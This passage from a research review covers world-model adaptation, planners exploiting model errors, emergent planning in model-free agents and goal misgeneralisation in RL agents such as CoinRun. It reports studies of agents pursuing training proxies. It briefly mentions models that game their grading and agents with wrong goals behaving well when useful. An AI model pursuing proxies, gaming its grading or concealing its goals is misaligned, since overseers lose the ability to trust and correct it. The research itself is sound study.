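Keeping the evaluation fixed may not preserve the original goal. In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tried a similar method with DreamerV3 on a simulated rover with a jammed wheel, a spacecraft with failed thrusters and a robot arm with a bent screwdriver. All three agents recovered quickly at first, but their performance then became unstable and declined, especially in the spacecraft and screwdriver tasks. This probably happened because DreamerV3's reward predictor stayed the same while its input, the agent's internal memory, changed in meaning as the agent relearned the effects of its actions.

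Stale experience also remains a problem for DreamerV3. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained it to make a simulated figure walk and then doubled gravity. Between 30,000 and 90,000 frames after the change, the ordinary agent averaged a score of 256, while one that discarded most of its old experience averaged 459. A sudden rise in the agent's prediction errors revealed the change within 1,000 frames. But when gravity rose by only 50%, the ordinary agent recovered to about 900 and the other reached only about 716, because much of the old experience was still useful.

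A world model can also fail when the rules stay the same and only the place changes. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained Dyna and the 2022 version of TD-MPC in one room and tested their predictions in three others. Errors rose sharply when the agents received their position as coordinates on the whole map, but much less when they received their distance from nearby obstacles. Stepping forward has the same effect in every room, but coordinates from a new room lie outside the training range.

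None of these 2026 experiments repeats LoCA with DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2, the newer version of TD-MPC. The evidence that current agents struggle when rewards change therefore comes mainly from the moved-goal tasks. The evidence on TD-MPC is about its predictions in new places, not its choices after a devaluation.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner with the right goal can still choose badly by picking a plan that its world model overrates, a problem called *model exploitation*. Suppose one plan is worth 10, and the model predicts this correctly. All the others are worth 0, but the model has a 1-in-20 chance of rating each of them at 12. If the planner considers 10 of these bad plans, it will choose one of them about 40% of the time. If it considers 100, it will do so more than 99% of the time.

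*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent may exploit even a model with high average accuracy by seeking out the few states where the model is wrong. Model exploitation differs from reward tampering because the plan doesn't earn the predicted reward when the agent carries it out.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in publicly released world models. One common search method generates 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, generates 300 more like them and repeats. The researchers carried out the planner's current plan after every round. In a task that involved going through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The model predicted that the plans were getting better throughout the first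 30 rounds.

In seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method tested, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, so a long search doesn't always have this effect.

In the wall task, the cause was an error in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving only half as far as it did in the images, and the model learned from both. Standard accuracy checks had looked normal, but the planner found actions that exploited the inconsistency. When Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, success rose from 39% to 82%.

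The model's predictions of plan quality barely distinguished failures from successes, scoring only 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to infer from the predicted states what actions would have produced them. The planner then penalised any plan whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the wall task to 76% without correcting the data, but brought no significant benefit in the six combinations where there was little trouble to begin with.

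Another remedy is to train the model on the planner's mistakes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) found that planners often propose actions unlike those in the training data, which lead the model into unfamiliar states where its errors accumulate. The researchers corrected the resulting trajectories and used them for further training. Agents can also carry out only part of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This limits the damage from one bad prediction, but Tian and colleagues' check still raised success from 70% to 81% when the agent replanned in a task with a robot arm and a cube.

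Devaluation makes model exploitation more likely. An agent that has spent most of its training on routes to T1 has less experience of those to T2, so its model is least reliable where it now has to plan.

### What a planner needs besides a world model

A world model makes outcome sensitivity possible, but the agent also needs accurate predictions for routes it no longer usually takes, and those predictions must not depend on its old policy. When something changes, it has to replace the outdated experience without losing the rest. It then has to either update its values everywhere they could affect a choice or search far enough ahead to make up for outdated values. Its search also needs some protection against plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

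How much an agent should revise its evaluation of outcomes depends on what has changed. If a robot's wheel jams, the robot should keep its evaluations fixed while it learns to move again. If people want it to go somewhere else, they should be able to replace the goal without retraining the rest of the model. But if a familiar outcome has become worse, as in LoCA, the agent has to revise its evaluation from experience. A design that protects the goal from change can also keep the agent from learning that an outcome has lost its value.

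## Planning that emerges in agents trained without a model

"Model-free" can describe how an agent learns or how it chooses. A model-free training method adjusts an agent in response to rewards without using a world model, but the resulting agent might still choose by predicting what its actions will lead to. The policy-gradient learner at the junction couldn't do this because it had only two preferences to adjust. A large neural network has millions of adjustable connections and often a memory, so training could in principle turn part of it into a planner.

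### Learning with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task. A recurrent network carries some of its activity from one moment to the next, which gives it a memory. At each step, the network received the current state, its last action and the reward it had just earned. They trained it using a policy gradient with a learned value estimate as the baseline.

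Each first choice led to its usual second-stage state 80% of the time. One of these states gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and before each trial there was a 2.5% chance that these probabilities would swap. After 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, the researchers froze the network's *weights*, the connection strengths that training adjusts, and tested it on 300 more episodes. The network still adapted when the rewards swapped, even though the policy gradient could no longer change its weights, and its choices showed the interaction between reward and transition that researchers associate with planning.

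The network's activity must have done this learning. A single memory unit is enough to show how. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, exactly one of which is good at any time, and its memory unit has activity m:

m ← 0.8 × m + evidence

The evidence is +1 if the left lever just paid or the right lever just failed, and −1 otherwise. The agent presses left whenever m is above 0. Starting from 0, m changes like this:

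| Result | m afterwards | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 1 | Left |
| Left pays | 1.8 | Left |
| Left fails | 0.44 | Left |
| Left fails | −0.65 | Right |

The agent has learned to switch levers, although the weight of 0.8 never changed. Slow training would tune that weight over thousands of episodes, while the activity m changes with every result. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning* because one learning process produces another. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) developed the same idea in parallel in *RL^2* and called the two processes "slow" and "fast".

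Wang and colleagues' network had 48 memory units, with gates that let new inputs alter how much each unit retained, so it could change how fast it learned. In another task, it learned faster when the chances of reward changed often than when they were stable, as people do. Its fast learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 rate the researchers used to train its weights.

Wang and colleagues propose that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex and connected areas, which then learn quickly within a task through their activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) cites supporting evidence from a task in which the rewarded choice reversed. Learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on activity there. If this account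 is right, the brain's planner could be a product of model-free training. The theory predicts that disrupting dopamine signals early in training would keep animals from developing planned behaviour in the two-step task.

### Whether the network was planning

The two-step result has a simpler explanation, because the transitions stayed the same throughout training. The network could have followed a latent-state strategy, inferring which second-stage state was good and making a stored response. Wang and colleagues used the influence of earlier trials to rule out one model-free alternative, but the latent-state agent that Akam and colleagues simulated also passes that kind of check.

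The network's prediction errors don't show whether it was planning, either. A simulated planner's errors explained 89% of their variation, and the network's errors had essentially no relation to the part of the model-free errors that the planner's couldn't explain. But the simulated planner also worked by tracking which state was good, so a network that only inferred this and made a stored response would probably have produced similar errors.

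*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by much the same team, reported a similar result on the two-step task. The researchers suspected that their network was in fact using a model-free strategy with a suitable description of the situation. They expected this kind of training to produce methods in "a grey area between model-free and model-based RL".

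The 2016 experiments also show how closely the fast learning fits the training tasks. Some networks were trained on pairs of levers whose reward probabilities always added up to 1, so a success on one lever was evidence against the other. These networks did better on such pairs than a network trained on unrelated levers, but worse on unrelated ones. The single memory unit would have the same problem with unrelated levers, because its rule counts every failure on the right lever as evidence for the left one.

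The networks could handle new objects, however. In a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow first gave to monkeys, an agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always brings a reward and the other never does. Successful networks chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with pictures they had never seen in training, though the rule was the same as in training.

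### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

An agent's choices alone can't show whether its network is planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network's internals in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

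The agent is a recurrent network with three layers, trained by a model-free method on 250 million steps of play. Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, and the researchers call each update a *tick*. The network has no separate world model or search procedure.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets the result influence what it does. They expected a planning agent to represent two facts about each square:

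- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever will
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever will

They looked for these facts with *linear probes*, simple classifiers applied to a network's activity. A probe multiplies the 32 numbers for a square by its own weights and adds up the results to score each of five answers: up, down, left, right or never. With only 160 weights, it can do little computation beyond what the network has already done. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network evidently stores its plan for each square at the matching place in its layers.

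Drawing the probes' outputs as arrows on the board produces a map of the plan. The arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing. From tick to tick, several paths grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some examples, the network first marks a direct route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one because the direct one won't work. In others, it changes which box will go to which target.

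Bush and colleagues tested whether plans improve with time by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over these ticks, so the plan was getting closer to what the agent would eventually do. Extra time also helps such agents solve more puzzles. To find out when this ability appeared, they saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The copies whose future moves the probes predicted best also gained the most from extra time on 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles.

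A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could reach a target by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short way. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short way, and the weights for a suitable direction at one square to start it on the long way. They counted a success only if the agent went on to solve the puzzle by the long way. For comparison, they repeated this with weights from untrained probes:

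| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest of the plan. They were therefore unlikely to be simply pushing the agent from square to square. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it consists mainly of examples.

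The network also formed plans in situations it had not trained on, including puzzles with extra boxes and puzzles in which walls appeared or disappeared during play. These examples suggest that it can respond without retraining when an action's outcome changes. But the network's design suits the game, since its layers have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

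### Foraging in a larger world

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a less tidy setting, a simulated world called ForageWorld. It is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees only the nearest 9 by 11. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, avoid predators and sleep when tired. Food runs out where it has been eating, so it must move on and come back later. It earns reward by keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The researchers trained recurrent networks by a policy gradient, then froze the weights and tested the networks in new arenas.

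The agents first explored in widening loops and then returned to useful places by direct routes. The researchers analysed which feeding place an agent would return to, using information from 50 steps before it ate there. Agents favoured places where they had seen more cows and eaten less, and avoided places where they had met more predators. A network without recurrence did much worse, so memory was important.

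The researchers could also predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from the network's activity, more accurately than a simple estimate based on its average movement. They interpret this as a sign of long-range planning, but the future position of an agent that follows regular routes is predictable whether or not it chose them by looking ahead. The researchers did not test whether changing the predicted positions would change the agent's path, although Bush and colleagues ran this kind of test on Sokoban plans.

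Besides earning reward, the agents trained to report their position relative to where they had started. When agents trained without this extra task, the researchers could no longer predict positions better than chance, and the agents performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Reward alone therefore didn't produce the internal map, although even the agents trained on the extra task had no model for predicting the results of their actions.

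### What a general agent must encode

These experiments show that a network can learn something like planning, but they don't show when it must. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with a proof that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, however it was trained.

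The agent in the theorem receives a goal as an input and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger". The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, here 3. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The agent has to satisfy a *regret bound*, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent, for every goal up to depth n:

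P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent can see the current state.

Under these conditions, someone who can only give the agent goals and watch its actions can estimate every transition probability. For example, suppose an ideal agent knows that pressing the rat's lever delivers a pellet 90% of the time. An experimenter offers it a choice between two goals, each involving ten presses. It achieves the first if at most r presses deliver a pellet and the second if more than r do. Each goal also requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the agent has chosen.

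The chance of more than eight pellets is about 74%, so when r is 8 the agent goes for "more than r". When r is 9, that option requires ten pellets out of ten, which has a chance of only 35%, so the agent switches to "at most r". The experimenter never sees a pellet arrive, but can infer from the switch at 9 out of 10 that the probability is about 0.9. The same method works for other actions and states. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has an error:

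error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the true probability P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of depth 11 and 0.045 for goals of depth 101. An agent that can pursue longer sequences must therefore encode a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, not estimate how likely it is, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed some goals completely and so violated the regret bound, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

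*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they can't fully observe. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two options by tossing a coin could satisfy a looser bound even though its choices would reveal nothing.

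Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough to estimate the probability from an agent's choices. For example, the experimenter can ask for either a single press that fails or a run of r presses that all succeed. If each press has a 90% chance of giving a pellet, the chance of a single failure is 0.1, while the chance of a successful run is 0.109 for 21 presses and 0.098 for 22. An ideal agent therefore goes for the run when r is 21 but not when r is 22, and the experimenter can infer from this that the chance of a pellet is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

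The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world. The proof also sets no time limit, so apart from its first action, an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random until the required events have happened.

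The theorem's most important limit for the question of outcomes is that people supply the goals. It concerns what an agent must know to pursue goals it receives, not which goals it would adopt by itself. The recovered model contains transition probabilities but no reward function. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a vast table would not be planning, even though the table would encode the same model.

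### The dispute over goal-directedness

A lookup table also features in a disagreement about what makes an agent goal-directed. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post on AI safety, discusses an example by the researcher Rohin Shah. Two programs play noughts and crosses identically, but one searches through the possible moves and the other looks up each position in a table. Shah finds it natural to call only the searching program goal-driven. The post connects this with the textbook pairing of model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with habit.

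Shah, who apparently wrote the first reply, agrees that model-based agents are typically goal-directed, because they search for a course of action that achieves high reward, but argues that powerful model-free agents usually are too. Examples include OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex strategy games, and the board-game program AlphaZero with its search switched off. On this view, goal-directedness comes in degrees and doesn't require an explicit model, so even an agent that gets through a maze by always keeping its right hand on the wall seems somewhat goal-directed.

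The two sides partly use different criteria. Shah considers an agent goal-directed if people can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal, whatever happens inside the agent. The devaluation and contingency tests also concern behaviour, but they specify the new circumstances. The maze-walker does badly when its actions stop leading to the outcome. If someone moves the exit to the middle of the maze, beside a wall that connects to no other, the right-hand rule can lead it round the same loop forever.

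The Sokoban agent gives each side some support. It was trained with a model-free method and still finds new routes to its goal, as one would expect from the reply. But it seems to find them by predicting the effects of its moves, so it could also count as a model-based controller that model-free training happened to produce.

### What happens when the outcome loses its value

An agent that can plan a new route may still fail to notice that its destination is no longer worth reaching. The Sokoban agent's input is a description of the board, so it can plan around a new wall. But if pushing a box onto a target starts to earn a penalty, the board looks the same as before, and an agent with frozen weights will plan the same moves. Further training would help only after the agent had incurred penalties, so it would still fail a devaluation test. An agent could also plan skilfully towards the wrong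 result if its fixed goal is not the one its trainers intended, a problem that researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.

Other agents receive some information about what outcomes are worth, and this determines what they can do with frozen weights. The last column of the table gives predictions based on how the agents work, not experimental results:

| Agent | Information about worth | Likely response when an outcome loses its value |
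|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agent | None | Keeps planning for the old outcome |
| Foraging agent | Its own hunger, thirst, energy and health | Seeks less food when full, but may keep eating a food that has become harmful |
| Two-step network | The reward it has just received | Changes after poor rewards in the task; may not use bad news from elsewhere |
| Goal-conditioned agent | The goal it receives | Changes when someone gives it a different goal |

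The foraging agent responds to a full stomach much as a rat does after a large free meal, but this would be weak evidence of planning. The agent was sometimes hungry and sometimes full during training, so it could have learned to ignore cows when full as a direct response. Unlike Balleine and Dickinson's rats, it would not face a new level of hunger in the test.

The two-step network has the opposite limitation to the Sokoban agent. It adapts when rewards move, as they often did in training, but might not adapt if the transitions reversed. A proper devaluation test, like the one suggested for rats, could have one second-stage state deliver food and the other water. The experimenter would then give the network the food outside the task, paired with a penalty, and return it to the first choice. The penalty might not affect that choice, because nothing in training had taught the network that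 events outside the task matter.

If training included many such episodes, the network would probably learn to pass. Its behaviour would then be sensitive to devaluation, though perhaps only for the kinds of change it had trained on. An experimenter could check by adding a third outcome, such as juice, whose value never changes during training, and making it bad afterwards. If the network immediately avoided the route to juice, it would have learned something general about outcomes and their value, rather than just one response for food and another for water.

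## What trained agents pursue when goals and training cues come apart

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a *proxy*, something that merely accompanied reward during training, instead of the intended outcome. This can happen even when the reward function is correct, if training rarely or never made the agent choose between the two.

### The agent that ran past the coin

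The best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned by PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that trains an actor and a critic together. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

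An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so success rates can be misleading. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it died or got stuck less often.

Agents can also learn proxies other than position, such as color. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

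A little variety in training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them wherever they were.

### How this differs from a habit

The overtrained rat presses a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat, because the lever itself now triggers pressing. The CoinRun agent can't repeat a single response, because each level has a new layout that requires different moves and jumps. It still goes to the end of the level, where the coin was during training, even when the coin is somewhere else.

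Langosco and colleagues proposed measuring this difference by estimating whether a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some square or a device following a fixed rule. They estimated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading to where the goal used to be, but 0.07 for a path from a memorised route that failed once the starting point moved.

An agent can pursue the wrong outcome and also be insensitive to what that outcome is worth. For example, the CoinRun agent with frozen weights would, like the Sokoban agent, keep heading for its usual destination even if it began to lose points for reaching it.

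It is also hard to say exactly what the agent pursues. Its critic gave the highest values to positions at the end wall, and whether the coin was present made no clear difference to those values. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it on all 114 occasions and kept going right, away from the highest-valued position. The actor's behavior therefore fits "move right" better than the "reach the wall" goal that the critic's values suggest.

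### Training on one goal and then another

Developers often train AI systems in several stages with different objectives, so an earlier goal might survive later training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes containing coloured shapes. They used PPO to train 12 agents to reach one object each, then to train eight copies of each agent, each on a different second object, which gave another 96 agents.

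Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal. Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences among these objects. To check whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and assumed that choices depended only on the gap between scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

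For example, if an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If it chooses B over C equally often, the odds for A over C should be 16 to 1, or 94%. The agents' preferences were largely coherent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents, including others that trained with a distracting object in the maze.

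Brown and Young also predicted preferences from training history alone. Their method gives each colour and shape a value, and assumes that training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a target. The table shows a simplified version with a target of 1.4, in which all values start at 0 and every feature is equally easy to learn:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
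|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An agent that has trained on a red diamond already gives a red cross a value of 0.7, because it is red. This is 0.7 short of the target, so red and cross gain 0.35 each. The real agents showed the same effects. Features of the first goal kept much of their value after the second stage. A feature shared by both goals became stronger and reduced learning about the new feature. Reversing the order of the goals made a clear difference only when they shared a feature. Similar effects occur in animal conditioning, where an established cue can block learning about a new one.

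The full method also allows for differences between features. Shapes generally influenced the agents more than colours did, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence. With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Its accuracy was 79.03% when Brown and Young measured preference only from attempts that reached one of the two objects. They had fitted the method to these same agents, but its error barely rose on agents left out of the fitting.

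A version that ignored the order of training was almost as accurate (87.10%), while one that used only the last goal was 77.28% accurate. So an agent's earlier goals mattered a good deal, though their order usually made little difference. The experiments used a single network design and one training run per agent, so the pattern may not hold for other systems.

### Training against the largest regret

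If the proxy and the intended goal differ in only a few training levels, the agent may have little incentive to learn the difference. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how to make better use of these levels.

Ordinary training optimises for average reward. Suppose 1% of training levels are revealing, and an agent that pursues the proxy scores 0 on those and 1 on the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average may produce this agent. If 90% of the levels it meets later are revealing, its average falls to 0.1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can end with such a policy whenever the share of revealing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible average.

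Their alternative uses *regret*, defined for each level as:

regret = best possible return − return the agent earns

Minimax-regret training minimizes a policy's largest regret on any level. The agent in the example has a regret of 1 on revealing levels, however rare they are, so this training would rule it out. The researchers prove that if a policy can see each level's full layout and is within 0.02 of the minimax optimum, it also comes within 0.02 of the best possible return on any later mix of the same levels.

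In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret and makes the agent train on them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of them and 1% in the third. When cheese usually lay in one corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The most advanced method, which could edit levels and used the exact best return for each, worked in all three mazes even when only 1 level in 100,000 was revealing.

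The guarantee fails if the program can't find revealing levels or estimates their regret incorrectly. When there were no revealing levels, the most advanced method succeeded only if its edits could create some. Regret was hardest to estimate in the task with keys and chests. Suppose the best possible result is to open three chests, but the agent has never opened more than one. If the program uses the agent's best past result as the best possible return, it will estimate a regret of 0 when the agent opens one chest, although the true regret is 2. With estimates of this kind, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

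The method also needs a reward function that is correct on the revealing levels, so it would not stop models that game their grading.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 to detect ambiguity in an agent's training goal. Given examples of the agent's behaviour in a cheese maze, GPT-4 identified in 80% of queries that the cheese was always in the same area. The researchers then trained a reward model on GPT-4's judgements of the agent's behaviour in more varied mazes, and used it for the rest of the agent's training. This helped in most settings where the cheese had moved around a little during training, but not when it had always been in the same corner. The agent finished its training in the original mazes, so if the cheese never moved there, even a better reward model could not reward reaching the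 cheese without also rewarding reaching the corner.

### Whether a planner would avoid the proxy

All the agents in these experiments learned with PPO. The two theorems apply more widely because they depend on how much reward a policy earns, not on how it selects actions, so a planner could also pursue a proxy.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how a more accurate world model can make things worse. If the learned reward model of a planner such as PlaNet has a systematic error, a better world model lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a planner might learn to predict reward at the wall and plan an efficient route there that bypasses the coin. This is plausible because the critic learned to predict reward from the same levels, and its predictions did not depend on the coin.

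One practical advantage of a planner with a separate reward model is that researchers can compare the rewards the model predicts at the coin and at the wall before the planner acts. They may also be able to correct the error without retraining the planner's world model.

No published experiment appears to have tested a planner for goal misgeneralisation in this way. The closest studies leave the question open:

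- Tamassia and colleagues moved the goal for DreamerV3 but also gave it the correct rewards for the new position, so their experiment doesn't show where it would have gone without them.
- *AnyGoal* (2026) tested world models trained on a task called Push-T on a variant, Avoid-T, that required only familiar kinds of movement. They performed poorly because their predictions were wrong, which is a failure of competence.
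- *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that planners that set their own targets will misgeneralise less if they learn to reject infeasible ones. But the wall in CoinRun is a perfectly feasible target.

### Language models and the two-step task

Language-model agents first learn to predict text, much of which describes the results of actions. Developers then often train them on rewarded tasks using policy gradients, which are model-free, so model-free training may be shaping a network that already contains something like a world model. These agents can also learn from what happens in a conversation while their weights stay fixed, as Wang and colleagues' recurrent network did within an episode.

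In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) presented the two-step task to GPT-3 as text and found signs of model-based learning. This was evidence that a language model could use transitions described in its input. The experiment did not show how rewards during training affect a model's choices, because GPT-3's weights did not change during the task.

In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) ran the task on seven open models and two commercial ones, most of them built to make quick decisions. Their average rewards ranged from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.50 for random choice. These scores are weak evidence of whether the models plan, because planning brings almost no extra reward in the original task.

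Other work uses the task for a different purpose. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, including this one, so if it chooses as people do, it may only have learned to imitate them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that the task requires learning from feedback, evaluation that uses the transitions, and memory, and that anyone who explains a model's choices by these components should show that the model has them. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, used language models to improve theories of how people choose in the task.

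No published study appears to have checked the strongest current models for the interaction between reward and transition. Researchers who found a clear interaction would still need further tests, such as reversing the transitions, to rule out shortcuts that can look like planning.

### A devaluation test for language models

A more direct test would make an outcome worthless after a language-model agent has learned to earn it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes such a test. The agent first earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then devalues the outcome, either by ceasing to reward it in a separate phase without announcing the change, or by telling the agent that the outcome has lost its value. Finally, the agent responds to the cues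 again without feedback.

The silent version is closer to making a rat ill away from the lever. The agent learns separately which response earns the outcome and that the outcome is now worthless, and it has to combine the two to succeed. It should encounter the worthless outcome without making the trained response, because otherwise it could simply relearn the response. A failure would be hard to interpret if the reward existed only as a number in the training process. The agent could not observe that number fall to zero, and as the REINFORCE example showed, a policy gradient without a baseline makes no adjustment when the reward is zero. The experimenter would need to include the reward in the agent's input.

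Telling the agent that an outcome's value has changed resembles telling students that a treasure now costs them money. If the agent kept responding even though it understood the message and knew which response earned which outcome, that would be good evidence that its response no longer depended on the outcome's value. If it stopped, it could evidently use a statement about value to change a trained response, though it might only have treated the statement as an instruction to stop. Stopping also would not show that it could learn the new value from experience.

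Schulz and Scheuber designed the test to compare two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people, which make different predictions about an agent that keeps responding:

| Explanation | Effect of training length | Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Silencing the pathway from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists after brief and long training | Impaired | Agent keeps responding |
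| Excessive habit | Persists only after long training | Intact | Agent stops responding |

Behaviour alone would not show whether a language model had formed a habit, because a simple task has many possible solutions. The model has also learned from text about how overtrained animals and people behave, so it could respond as that text describes without having formed a habit. This is a realistic concern. An earlier study found that GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after it read about a trauma and fell after it read a relaxation exercise, but when Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict how a person would score, all three predicted both changes.

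One check is to give an untrained copy of the agent a written account of the training. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, reading about the training was enough to produce the behaviour. Silencing the pathway from cue to response would be more informative, because it leaves the text the agent reads unchanged. But researchers would first have to find such a pathway, and a language model may not have a separate one.

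*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two more reasons to look inside an agent. An agent with the right goal may lack the ability to achieve it, and one with the wrong goal may behave well when that is useful to it. The study therefore changes the agent's surroundings and also probes its internal activity for information about the goal.

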